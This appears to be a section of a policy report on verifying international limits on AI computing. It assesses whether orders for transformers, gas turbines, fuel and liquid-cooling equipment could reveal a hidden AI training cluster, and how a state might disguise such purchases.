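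The forecast is uncertain. The researchers assume that 4.6% of the materials used in a broad class of electrical machinery go into this equipment. In past data, that share ranges from 4.15% to 4.99%, which would put the total shortfall between 37% and 21%. They also leave out factory capacity and lead times, so their model shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026. T&D World's *Report Warns of Worsening Transformer Shortages Amid Rising U.S. Power Demand* (2025) reports that Wood Mackenzie projected a 30% shortage of power transformers for 2025. Long queues in both years fit that projection better.

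A persistent shortage would help a verifier only against buyers who have to wait. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that transformers will go first to whoever can pay the highest premium. A government building a secret data center could easily be that buyer, and paying extra wouldn't look odd when commercial developers do the same.

### Who makes transformers

Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova make large transformers in several countries. HD Hyundai Electric makes them in South Korea, and Prolec has major factories in Mexico. *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid* (Behr, 2022) reports that the United States alone had eight manufacturers of high-voltage transformers in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's claim that only a handful of facilities in the world can build utility-scale units may therefore be true only of the very largest. A verifier watching for units of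 85 MVA would have to follow at least dozens of companies.

Each company's market share is hard to establish because data on factory output are often proprietary, as Yao and Dvorkin note. Trade figures are clearer. The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers and half of its distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Mexico supplies 34% of US transformer imports by value and sends about 95% of its own transformer exports to the United States. Someone who bought a new large transformer for a hidden data center in the United States would therefore probably leave a record abroad.

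That isn't true of China. Companies such as TBEA and China XD build transformers for China's 1,000-kilovolt transmission lines, which are much harder to make than anything the reference cluster needs. China also exports transformers, and foreign customs offices can record those exports, but not a Chinese data center's order from a Chinese factory. A state-owned manufacturer could also send the builder a unit made for an export customer or a domestic utility.

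### The reference cluster compared with annual output

The Johns Hopkins study assigns 5.67 MVA of grid transformers to each megawatt of new generation, including 2.25 MVA for transmission. At that ratio, transmission transformers make up roughly 293 GVA of the 739 GVA the US needs in 2030, or some 3,400 units of 85 MVA. The reference cluster would need two such units. Total equipment needs in 2025 were about a quarter of the 2030 level, so the cluster would have needed two of roughly 900 units that year.

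China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If its need for transmission transformers scales with generation, it would require the equivalent of about 7,000 such units a year by 2030. The reference cluster's two transformers would add 0.03% to that and make up less than 0.02% of world output. These figures are based on estimates of need, not counts of factory shipments, but the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of a hundred before two transformers visibly changed national totals.

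The smaller transformers are easier to notice when compared with their own market. Under moderate growth, Yao and Dvorkin expect US data centers to need about 12 GVA of their own transformers in 2030. The reference cluster's 167 MVA would be 1.4% of that. But this comparison works only if the verifier knows which small transformers are going to data centers, and a buyer hiding a data center would claim another use.

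Many buyers have legitimate reasons to order the same equipment. Utilities need transformers to replace old ones and to serve new customers. Wind farms, solar farms and other power plants need step-up transformers. US demand for these rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Dunlop cites. Fortune reports that it nearly tripled, which would be a rise of just under 200%. Demand for substation transformers, the type that the reference cluster would use, rose 116% over the same period. Smelters, steel mills, refineries and chip factories also buy substation transformers.

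Openly declared data centers are also buying more electrical equipment. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Hubbell, a US supplier, sold over 80% more to data centers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its sales to light industry were also strong. An order from an unfamiliar company is therefore less suspicious than it was a few years ago. According to Global Data Center Hub, developers now buy power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval, so an order with no customer behind it is also less suspicious.

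### Transformers and switchgear against the five tests

The next table rates each item on the five tests of a useful indicator. The ratings are rough judgments for a site that takes its power from the grid.

| Item | Few suppliers | Long warning | Specific to AI | Hard to avoid | Visible from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | Partly | Yes, if the buyer has to queue | No | Partly | If imported |
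| Transformers of 2.5–3 MVA | No | Partly | No | Yes | If imported |
| High-voltage switchgear | Partly | Probably | No | Partly | If imported |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | No | Partly | No | Yes | If imported |

Orders for transformers and switchgear don't show what the electricity is for, so they can't distinguish a data center from other users of power. The smaller equipment also has too many suppliers to watch. High-voltage transformers are more promising, but a data center may not need a new one if it has its own power plant or uses an existing industrial substation.

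In import records, a single international customs code covers all oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA. Two 85 MVA units for a data center would fall under the same code as a 500 MVA unit for a power station, so a verifier would need the weight, price or product description to tell them apart.

Large transformers may be most useful as evidence because their manufacturers have to know where they are going. They need the voltages on both sides, the space available and the route to the site before they can finish the design. If an agreement required manufacturers to report these details, a verifier could match each unit to a known substation, power station or factory and investigate the few that matched nothing. With the equivalent of a few thousand units a year in the United States, this would be laborious but possible. Inspectors would still have to visit the unexplained sites.

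Such a register would catch a careless builder more easily than a careful one. A state could order a data center's transformer in the name of a real steel mill and move it later. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the transformer had been installed at the mill, not only that the address was genuine.

### Electrical steel and bushings

Sales of transformer materials and parts are harder to link to a data center than sales of transformers, although there are fewer suppliers to watch. Grain-oriented steel, for example, goes into transformers of all kinds, and the mill that sells it often doesn't know which transformer it will end up in.

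A bigger problem is that a cluster's transformers contain little of the steel a verifier would have to track. Yao and Dvorkin use a figure of 1,030 tons of steel per GVA for grid transformers. At that rate, the reference cluster's two main transformers contain about 172 tons, only part of which is electrical steel. US manufacturers of the equipment in the study would use about 564,000 tons of steel in 2030. A 1% error in a verifier's accounts of that steel would be enough to hide the main transformers of about 33 reference clusters.

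Bushings are better suited to tracking because they are finished parts that suppliers can number and record individually. Each transformer needs a small set of them, and a two-year lead time would put the order early in the project. But a bushing's rating shows the voltage and current it can handle, which is even less informative than the transformer order. Utilities also buy bushings to replace old ones.

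Watching these inputs would help mainly against a country that builds its own transformers but imports some of the parts. A sudden rise in its imports of bushings or core steel could show that it was building more transformers than its declared projects needed, but only if the rise was much larger than one cluster would cause.

China would be a difficult case here too, because Baosteel and other Chinese mills produce grain-oriented steel. The Climate Leadership Council is concerned instead that countries exporting transformers to the United States rely on Chinese inputs. China's October 2025 export controls, now paused, covered some foreign-made products that contained rare earths processed in China. Similar rules for transformer parts could give China information about other countries' equipment while giving those countries little about China's.

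## Supply data on backup generators, gas turbines and gas engines

A builder who uses captive power to avoid ordering large transformers has to order a power plant instead, and only a few companies make the largest machines used in power plants. Backup generators are a separate purchase and much weaker evidence of a hidden cluster.

### Backup diesel generators

A backup generator might run for an hour a month in tests and a few hours a year during power cuts. Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce (under the mtu brand) and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are among the main makers of the 2 to 3 MW diesel engines that large data centers use. Many smaller firms buy these engines and assemble them into complete generators, so the engine maker may not know who the final customer is.

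Hospitals, airports and waterworks buy the same generators, but rarely the 50 or more that the reference cluster would need. An order that large for one address is therefore good evidence of a data center. It is weaker evidence of a hidden AI data center, because a training cluster can do without backup more easily than an ordinary cloud facility. A site with a very large power supply and hardly any backup may be more suspicious than one with many generators.

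Backup generators would be a poor main source of power because they burn so much fuel. At 40% efficiency, generating 150 MW takes about 900,000 liters of diesel a day, or 30 tanker loads. Testing the same generators at full load for an hour a month would take only about 15 tanker loads a year. A builder could run on diesel for a few weeks while waiting for a better supply, but anyone watching the road would notice the tankers.

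### Sites that bypass the grid

Orders for captive power plants could reveal sites that do not show up in grid data. One of Parshall's methods for finding hidden clusters compares the power entering part of the grid with the power that meters record downstream. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used similar comparisons to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by over 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower drew 20 to 40 kW. The reference cluster would draw about 5,000 times as much, so a utility that cooperated with a verifier would be very unlikely to miss it.

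That comparison leaves out sites with their own gas plants, and Parshall leaves off-grid generation for future work. A builder could also put the cluster inside a refinery or steel mill that already generates its own power. Parshall assumes that a host needs at least five times the load of the cluster it hides, or the extra demand would be noticeable. The reference cluster would therefore need a host that draws about 750 MW, and very few exist. If a smaller factory added 150 MW of generation, a verifier could check whether its production had grown enough to need the extra power.

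Captive power at data centers is still uncommon but growing fast. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* (2026) draws on a study of 59 such projects. It estimates that about 2 GW is already running, enough for 13 reference clusters, and forecasts 3 GW by the end of 2026 and perhaps 13 GW by the end of 2027. An order for a data center's own power plant would have looked odd a few years ago but may look routine by 2028.

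Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, shows how quickly a company can now build this way. City permits show that between April and June 2026 Meta began putting up five tents for AI chips, each covering about 11,600 square meters. Satellite images show that all five are standing. The first five conventional buildings at the site took two to three years. The pipeline company Williams is building two off-grid 200 MW plants to power the tents, and either one could run the reference cluster. Cleanview reports that Williams had nearly finished both after about a year of construction.

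Williams therefore started the power plants several months before Meta started the tents, and somebody must have secured the generating equipment before that. Building with tents leaves much less time to spot the data center itself by satellite. The power plant becomes the slowest part of the project, so a verifier who watches for generating equipment could have a larger head start over one who watches only for new buildings.

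### Types of power plant

The next table shows how many machines it would take to supply the reference cluster's 150 MW, including one spare. The sizes and efficiencies are typical catalog values, except the small industrial turbine's size, which comes from a 2026 order. Efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity.

| Type | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Units needed, with one spare |
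|---|---|---|---|
| Large heavy-frame turbine | 300–400 MW | About 43% | 2 |
| Smaller heavy-frame turbine | 90 MW | About 34% | 3 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 50 MW | About 40% | 4 |
| Small industrial turbine | 14 MW | About 36% | 12 |
| Large gas engine | 18.8 MW | Up to 50% | 9 |
| Small gas engine | 2.5 MW | About 43% | 61 |
| Fuel cell module | 0.3 MW | 50–60% | 501 |

These numbers are minimums. Turbines lose output in hot weather, so a desert site might need an extra one, and a plant with 60 small engines would always have a few down for maintenance.

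**Heavy-frame turbines** are the large gas turbines that utilities install in power stations. The leading makers are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Adding a steam turbine that runs on the exhaust heat can raise efficiency above 60%, but it also adds a boiler, a condenser and more construction time. The largest models are a poor fit for the reference cluster because one could power two such clusters. It would waste fuel at half load, and the builder would have to buy a second one as a spare.

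**Aeroderivative turbines** are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They are lighter, start within minutes and arrive mostly assembled. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi also sell these, and Baker Hughes packages GE designs. Small industrial turbines fill a similar role. According to *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* (2026), Siemens Energy is supplying 119 SGT-400 turbines, totaling more than 1.7 GW, to a company that will build them into mobile power units for data centers and other customers. Twelve of these turbines would power the reference cluster. Siemens Energy's records might show only the company that builds the units, so a verifier would also need that company's sales records.

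**Gas engines** work like very large car engines. Wärtsilä of Finland makes some of the biggest, and INNIO Jenbacher of Austria, Caterpillar and Rolls-Royce make smaller ones. When demand falls, an operator can keep the plant efficient by shutting down some engines and running the rest at full load. In 2025 Wärtsilä announced an order for 15 engines, totaling 282 MW, for one US data center. The same year, INNIO agreed to supply 2.3 GW of engines in 25 MW groups to VoltaGrid, an on-site power provider. Oil fields, greenhouses, hospitals and factories also buy small gas engines, so a covert builder could split an order for 61 small engines into several purchases under the names of such customers. Hiding the purchase of nine of the largest engines this way would be much harder.

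**Fuel cells** generate electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, an American company, is the main supplier to data centers. In 2025 it promised to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days of the order. An order filled that quickly gives little warning, but it would be hard to disguise. Bloom planned to be able to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, so 150 MW would be about 8% of a year's output, and the company sells many of its products to data centers. If Bloom reported its orders to a verifier, a covert builder would probably avoid fuel cells.

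Williams is combining small turbines from Solar Turbines and Siemens Energy with Caterpillar engines at Meta's plants in Ohio. A buyer who mixes types and suppliers this way can take whatever is available soonest, and no single manufacturer sees the size of the whole plant.

### Order books in 2026

The queue for large turbines has grown quickly. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW of gas turbine orders and reservations at the end of September 2025. Nine months later it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company expected at least 130 GW by the end of 2026 (ServerNews, 2026, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж*).

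Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW of turbines between April and June 2026 and ended June with a backlog of 69 GW, according to Utility Dive's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026). *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts the wait for a Siemens turbine at about three years. It gives Mitsubishi's backlog as 35 GW in one place and 32 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025.

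| Company | Backlog, mid-2026 | What the figure includes | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | Orders and reservations | Now reserving for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | Orders only | About three years |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 32–35 GW | Orders | No single figure |

Siemens Energy leaves reservations out of its backlog, which makes the gap between it and GE Vernova look larger than it is. Siemens Energy expected its total with reservations included to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September 2026, according to S&P Global.

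GE Vernova's delivery dates depend on a large increase in production. Jaffe reports that the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and had sold more than half of its 2031 slots. Clearing 116 GW by the middle of 2031 would take about 23 GW a year, nearly double that quarter's pace. GE Vernova says that it can make 20 GW a year and plans to reach 30 GW in 2030. If it falls behind, customers will wait longer, and an order placed today will give even more warning of a data center.

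These figures combine all turbines, although models differ widely. A covert builder wouldn't necessarily have to wait the three-year average, as the speed of the Ohio plants suggests. Siemens Energy has also added about 30 units of capacity for medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans another 15, which should shorten the wait for the sizes that best suit the reference cluster.

The wait for a power plant engine is harder to estimate than the wait for a turbine, because the total order books of Wärtsilä and Caterpillar also include ship engines and, for Caterpillar, mining and construction machinery. Engine makers can raise output more easily than turbine makers because each engine is smaller, so a verifier should probably assume that engines will arrive a year or more sooner than the largest turbines.

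### Few enough orders to check individually

Large turbines have a major advantage over transformers as evidence because there are few enough orders to examine one by one. Siemens Energy (2025) sold 194 gas turbines in its 2025 fiscal year, so four turbines for the reference cluster would have been about 2% of the total. Mitsubishi booked ten orders for large-frame turbines between April and June 2026, four from the United States and six from Japan, according to Jaffe. GE Vernova has about 100 customers for gas power equipment in 25 countries, and ServerNews reports that 20% of them operate data centers.

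A small team could keep a file on each of those customers and check whether each turbine reached the power plant named in the contract. The team would have to watch more than three manufacturers, because Ansaldo Energia in Italy and Doosan Enerbility in South Korea also make heavy-frame turbines. Doosan has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders, according to a headline on ServerNews. The team would also need the records of the much larger number of firms that package, lease or refurbish smaller turbines.

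Utilities buy most large turbines, and refineries, chemical plants and gas exporters buy many of the rest. High prices have recently changed this mix. GE Vernova expected its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025, and the head of Siemens Energy said that data center demand had led many other customers to put off decisions. As industrial buyers wait, an unexplained order becomes more likely to come from a data center.

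An agreement that restricted AI data centers could remove much of the wait for turbines, because developers might cancel orders and leave finished turbines without buyers and open slots in the factories. Siemens Energy thinks demand could stay high through 2035 (Utility Dive, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026), but that outlook depends partly on data centers. Waiting times from 2026 are therefore an unreliable guide to how much warning a verifier would have under an agreement. To keep that warning, a verifier would have to track canceled and resold turbines from the agreement's first day.

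### Slot reservations

A manufacturer can build only a limited number of large turbines a year, so it sells slots in its production schedule. The customer pays a fee to reserve a slot for a particular delivery period and signs a firm order once the project has financing, permits and a final design. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average. The company was then sold out until its 2028 fiscal year, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

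Reserving a gas turbine leaves a financial record that a bank or an auditor could see long before the turbine is built. Siemens Energy's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* (2025) includes reservation fees among the advance payments that raised the cash flow of its gas business.

A verifier who learns of turbine reservations could get much earlier warning than one who sees only firm orders. Suppose a buyer reserves a slot 36 months before delivery, confirms the order nine months later, and starts running the cluster six months after the turbine arrives. Learning of the reservation at once would give the verifier 42 months of warning, compared with 33 months from the firm order.

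However, a reservation may not reveal what the turbine is for. In January 2025, Chevron, the investment firm Engine No. 1 and GE Vernova announced plans for up to 4 GW of gas plants beside US data centers, using seven of GE Vernova's largest turbines for the American market. The companies were open about the general purpose but named no data center customer, and Microsoft emerged as one only later. As with transformers, a verifier therefore can't treat an order without a named user as a sign of cheating.

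An agreement could still require customers to name the site and the user when they confirm an order. The manufacturer, like a transformer maker, already has to know the site by then, because the design depends on the local grid frequency, the type of gas, the altitude and the climate. Inspectors would also need to know about any transfer of a slot, because a covert builder could take over one reserved years earlier and get a turbine with very little warning.

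### What China and Russia can make themselves

Monitoring GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi would do little against a country that can build its own generating equipment, such as China. Dongfang Electric makes a 50 MW gas turbine that entered commercial service in 2023. Three of them could run the reference cluster, or four with a spare. A state-backed Chinese company test-fired a 300 MW model in 2024. Chinese shipyards and engine companies also produce gas turbines of around 25 MW and many sizes of gas engine.

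China could power a hidden cluster with coal instead of gas. Its factories make large numbers of steam turbines and boilers for coal plants, and many of its aluminum smelters already have their own coal plants. A cluster beside one of these smelters might need no foreign generating equipment. The plant's chimney and coal piles would be easy to see from above, but the plant would appear to serve the smelter.

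Russia has fewer choices. The manufacturer Power Machines has developed a turbine of about 155 MW, based on an older Siemens design, and United Engine Corporation makes one of about 110 MW. Both have been slow to reach regular production. Russia has much more experience with turbines of 16 and 25 MW, which it uses to pump gas through pipelines. Seven of the 25 MW turbines, including one spare, would power the reference cluster. Russia could probably supply one hidden site from its own factories, though it might have to divert turbines from a pipeline or power station.

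Both countries still depend on foreign companies for some of the best equipment. The blades just behind the burners are the hardest parts of a large turbine to make. The gas there is hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers cast each blade with tiny internal cooling channels, often as a single crystal, and coat it with ceramic. Two American companies, Howmet Aerospace and Precision Castparts, cast a large share of these blades for Western turbines. The most efficient large gas engines and their control systems also come mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan.

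This dependence is of limited use to a verifier because a covert builder can accept older technology. Less efficient turbines run at lower temperatures and can use simpler blades, which more countries can make. A turbine with 34% efficiency instead of 43% burns about a quarter more gas for the same electricity. That would be a serious cost for a commercial power company but a minor one for a government that badly wants a secret cluster.

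Foreign partnerships may provide better information. For example, Rolls-Royce makes large mtu diesel engines in China through a joint venture with the Chinese company Yuchai. Sales to Chinese data centers do not cross a border, but they should appear in the joint venture's books. It is unclear whether Rolls-Royce could legally share that information with a foreign verifier.

Russia has already shown that a buyer can break a promise about where turbines will go. In 2015 Siemens sold four turbines, each able to power the reference cluster, for a power plant at Taman in southern Russia. The contract ruled out using them in Crimea, where European sanctions prohibited such equipment. By July 2017 all four were in Crimea. Siemens sued, stopped some deliveries to Russian state customers and refused to help with installation. Russian contractors finished the work anyway, and the two new power plants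 in Crimea were running by 2019.

The diversion of these turbines didn't stay secret for long, partly because they were big and journalists were watching for them. But Siemens lost control of the equipment despite having an end-use declaration. A verifier would need to inspect turbines after delivery, and ideally again a few months later, since a buyer can pass the first inspection and then move them.

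### Gas connections and fuel deliveries

A captive power plant leaves evidence even after its equipment arrives, because it needs fuel around the clock. At 40% efficiency, the reference cluster would burn about 900,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, or 330 million a year. Large engines at 50% efficiency would cut daily use to 720,000 cubic meters.

Supplying that much gas by road would be easy to notice. A truck can carry roughly 45 cubic meters of liquefied natural gas, which expands about 600 times when it warms into gas. The site would need 33 deliveries a day, more than one an hour. Nearly every builder would want a pipeline instead, and the pipeline operator would have to approve the connection, install a meter and perhaps lay new pipe. That work could take a year or more and would give warning before the plant started, especially if the builder had found turbines outside the normal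 queue.

A verifier could then look for customers with a high and steady demand for gas, because a power plant serving a training cluster would run at nearly the same level day and night. Homes use far more gas in winter, and most power stations follow the daily rise and fall of electricity demand. Fertilizer plants, refineries and glassworks do use gas steadily, but a verifier could compare their consumption with their output. Utilities use a similar method to find stolen electricity, and applying it to gas would cover some of the off-grid sites that electricity meters miss.

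National gas statistics would not reveal the reference cluster, which would add less than 0.04% to the more than 900 billion cubic meters the United States uses each year. A verifier would need individual customers' records, which a government could falsify or withhold if it were building the cluster itself.

A builder can also put the cluster on a gas field. Oil companies burn off large amounts of gas that they can't sell, and generators beside the wells can use it without a pipeline connection. Satellites can measure these flares, so a flare that suddenly shrank might attract attention. But Russia has many remote fields with flares, and oil companies often have good reasons to put them out.

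### Maintenance as a continuing signal

The same machines need parts and specialists for as long as they run. GE Vernova's order book for all its businesses was worth $197 billion in autumn 2026, including $93 billion for services, according to ServerNews. Turbine customers commonly sign service contracts that last ten years or more. The manufacturer often monitors the turbine remotely, sends technicians for inspections and replaces worn parts.

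A large turbine typically needs a major inspection of its hot section after 24,000 to 32,000 hours, or about three to four years of continuous use. A hidden cluster could finish several training runs before the owner needed new blades, so orders for them would come much too late for early warning. But they would give a verifier another chance to find a site that had escaped notice, and the owner would have trouble explaining them if the turbine was supposed to be an idle spare or part of a plant that rarely ran.

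Gas engines need maintenance much sooner. Operators change spark plugs and other small parts every few thousand hours, and the engines consume lubricating oil as they run. At a typical rate of 0.3 grams per kilowatt-hour, the reference cluster's engines would use nearly 400 tons of oil a year. Many companies sell such oil, so a verifier could infer little from the total unless they already suspected the site.

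A covert owner could avoid most of these contacts by buying spare parts with the original order, training its own technicians and refusing remote monitoring. But it would then have to order more parts than a normal customer, and the manufacturer would know that it had turned down a service contract. Some military and state-owned customers do this for ordinary security reasons, but if a supposedly commercial factory in a remote area did it, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

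## Supply data on liquid-cooling and heat-rejection equipment

A hidden cluster has to get rid of its heat regardless of its power source, and the reference cluster's computing equipment produces about 125 MW of it. Some cooling parts have almost no use outside dense computing, which makes them a more specific sign of a data center than any transformer or turbine. But builders order cooling equipment later than power equipment, and those using older servers can do without the most specialized parts.

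### How heat gets from the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled server, a metal cold plate sits on each of the hottest chips, and coolant runs through narrow channels inside it. The channels in high-end plates are about 0.2 mm wide, according to *Cooling Becomes AI's Bottleneck and How Chinese Manufacturers Are Breaking In* (Zhou, 2026). The warmed coolant leaves through a hose and enters a manifold, a pipe with many branches that serves the whole rack. Quick-disconnect couplings join the hoses to the manifold and seal themselves when a technician pulls out a server. Zhou says that a coupling must survive being connected and disconnected more than 5,000 times without leaking.

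The manifold leads to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), where a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's own water loop. That loop can end at a chiller, which is a large refrigerator; a dry cooler, which NVIDIA compares to a car radiator; or a cooling tower, which evaporates some of the water.

The cooling equipment closest to the chip is the most specific to AI data centers. Ontiveros and colleagues say that direct liquid cooling was long confined to government supercomputers and Google's own AI hardware. The research firm MarketsandMarkets estimates that very large cloud data centers accounted for 77% of spending on coolant distribution units (CDUs) in 2025. Chillers, dry coolers and cooling towers are less specific because offices, hospitals and factories also use them.

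Data on cold-plate sales is less useful to a verifier than it might seem for such a specialized part, because server makers usually fit the plates before shipping. A smuggled rack would already contain them, just as a smuggled accelerator already contains its HBM. The builder would still need CDUs and pipework to run the rack.

### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

Air can remove only about 20 to 30 kW from a rack, according to Zhou. A GB200 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's chips, draws 132 kW in the version Zhou describes. Liquid removes 115 kW of that and air removes the other 17 kW. The newer Vera Rubin rack draws over 190 kW and has no fans.

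Ontiveros and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 165 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt. Cooling 132 kW with air alone would therefore take more than 10 cubic meters of air per second. That air would move through the front of an ordinary rack at about 30 km/h. The power a fan uses rises with the cube of its speed, so pushing five times as much air through the same fans takes about 125 times the power.

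Builders can avoid the problem by spreading the chips out. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform and ASIC Chip Upgrades to Boost Liquid Cooling Penetration* reports that less dense servers from the GB200's generation still use air cooling. Builders can also use a rear-door heat exchanger, which is a radiator in the door of the rack. Ontiveros and colleagues say one with its own fans can handle more than 50 kW. The next table uses the servers' rated power to estimate how many racks the reference cluster would fill.

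| Hardware | Cooling | Power per rack | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, two per rack | Air | 20 kW | 6,250 |
| H100 servers, four per rack | Air, with rear-door heat exchangers | 41 kW | 3,125 |
| B200 servers, two per rack | Air | 29 kW | About 2,800 |
| GB200 racks | Mostly liquid | 132 kW | 556 |

At 2.5 square meters per rack, including aisles, the first design needs about 15,600 square meters of floor and the last about 1,400. The extra space may not matter to a builder with a large empty factory, and the loss of performance is probably more serious. Copper cables can link all 72 chips in a GB200 rack at very high speed, but an air-cooled server links only eight, so more of the traffic has to go over the slower network between servers.

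A data center that uses only air cooling also can't run the newest hardware, such as Vera Rubin. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026) projects that 53% of AI chips will use liquid cooling in 2026, up from about 33% in 2025, and nearly 60% in 2027. An order for liquid cooling is therefore good evidence of dense computing, but the lack of one proves little, because a party that stockpiled H100s could cool all of them with air.

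### Makers, acquisitions and new competitors

The table draws on several market overviews. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) names the leading makers of cold plates and couplings. In the market report *Coolant Distribution Units (CDU)*, Vertiv has the largest share of 2025 CDU revenue, at about 30%. ABI Research ranks the chiller makers among the top data center cooling companies, and Bizety's *Data Center Cooling. The Unseen Crisis of the 1, 100 Chip* (2025) lists the tower makers.

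| Equipment | Main makers |
|---|---|
| Cold plates | Cooler Master, Asia Vital Components, Auras, Boyd |
| Quick-disconnect couplings | CPC, Parker Hannifin, Danfoss, Stäubli |
| CDUs | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Eaton (through Boyd), nVent, Delta |
| Large chillers | Johnson Controls, Trane, Daikin, Carrier |
| Cooling towers | Baltimore Aircoil, Evapco, SPX |

Large industrial companies have been buying liquid-cooling specialists. Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that Ecolab agreed to buy CoolIT, a maker of CDUs and cold plates, and that Vertiv bought three smaller companies. By September 2026, *DCF Tours* (Vincent, 2026) was describing CoolIT's Calgary factory as Ecolab's and its production as industrial in scale. Creative Strategies' *Liquid Cooling* puts the total value of such deals at more than $15 billion. These acquisitions could help a verifier a little, because a company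 that sells both chillers and CDUs may receive one customer's orders for a whole cooling plant.

Sales of data center cooling equipment are growing fast enough to attract new competitors. Converge Digest reports that revenue was nearly 50% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Digitimes reports that Taiwanese companies already dominate cold plates, manifolds and CDUs for servers and are moving into couplings, which are harder to make. LG of South Korea has joined Nvidia's network of cooling partners, according to Compute Forecast's *LG Electronics Enters Nvidia’s AI Cooling Power Circle*.

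The clearest bottleneck, a shortage of quick disconnects that Ontiveros and colleagues reported in February 2025, seems to have eased. By November 2026, Danfoss had distributors keeping a minimum stock of hoses and couplings for rush orders, according to Stevens (2026), in *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*. This is Danfoss's own account, and demand is still heavy, but a builder who needs couplings quickly now has a better chance of getting them.

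Chinese manufacturers are a bigger problem for a verifier. Zhou describes the high-end market for cold plates, CDUs and couplings as a longstanding monopoly that Chinese companies are now breaking into. Envicool, based in Shenzhen, makes all three products, and Gree and Midea make large chillers. Their parts may not yet match the best foreign ones, but a hidden cluster in China could use them as long as they worked.

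The heat spreaders that Nvidia packages with its Rubin chips remain a bottleneck. TrendForce says that Jentech, a Taiwanese company, is their only supplier. Jentech's sales could help a verifier count new Rubin chips, but not locate clusters or count chips from other generations.

### Lead times in 2026

*Supply chain*, by the construction consultancy Linesight, gives global lead times of about 20 to 43 weeks for chillers, cooling towers and indoor air handlers. In the United States and Canada, cooling equipment took about 26 to 40 weeks in early 2026, compared with 100 to 105 weeks for large generators. More than 80% of suppliers of long-lead equipment are investing in new or larger factories.

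Given a 128-week wait for main transformers, a builder who wants the chillers to arrive at the same time would order them 20 to 25 months after the transformers. If the building takes two years, the chiller order would come more than a year after construction starts, when satellites could already have imaged the site. However, Linesight says long waits for electrical equipment have led developers to order cooling equipment earlier too.

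A cooling order could still be the first warning if the builder converts an existing factory, because little changes outside until the machines arrive. If the conversion took five months, as xAI's did in Memphis, the builder would have to order a chiller with a 40-week lead time about four months before work began.

Builders can sometimes get cooling equipment without waiting for a factory to make it. CFM Distributors' *Factory Lead Times* (2026) lists some air-cooled chillers that may be available in days. Trane Technologies (2026) overhauls old chillers and rents out cooling equipment. A single distributor is unlikely to have 76 large chillers in stock, but a builder could collect them from many sources.

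### Cooling equipment at smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten extend their comparison with US commercial buildings, which draws on a government survey, to smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Expected cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with such equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
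| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The smallest site fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with two to six cooling units. Nobody could distinguish an order for those units from ordinary air-conditioning sales. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test in which software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four below that size, although four is a very small sample.

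The first row is less reliable than it looks. Water-cooled plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, but larger sites don't have to use them. Abilene, which is many times bigger, uses air-cooled chillers. A builder could buy eight of those chillers for a 10 MW site and avoid cooling towers, which would look odd beside a small building.

The size categories also depend on the age of the chips. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for late 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 3.3 MW of IT power, too little to justify a water-cooled plant. A 10 MW site could then hold about 30,000.

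### Converting a cooling order into megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its researchers first identify the type of equipment and count the units. They then estimate the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers, using statistical relationships they found in the specifications of hundreds of products. One formula then gives the IT power:

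IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the equipment also has to remove.

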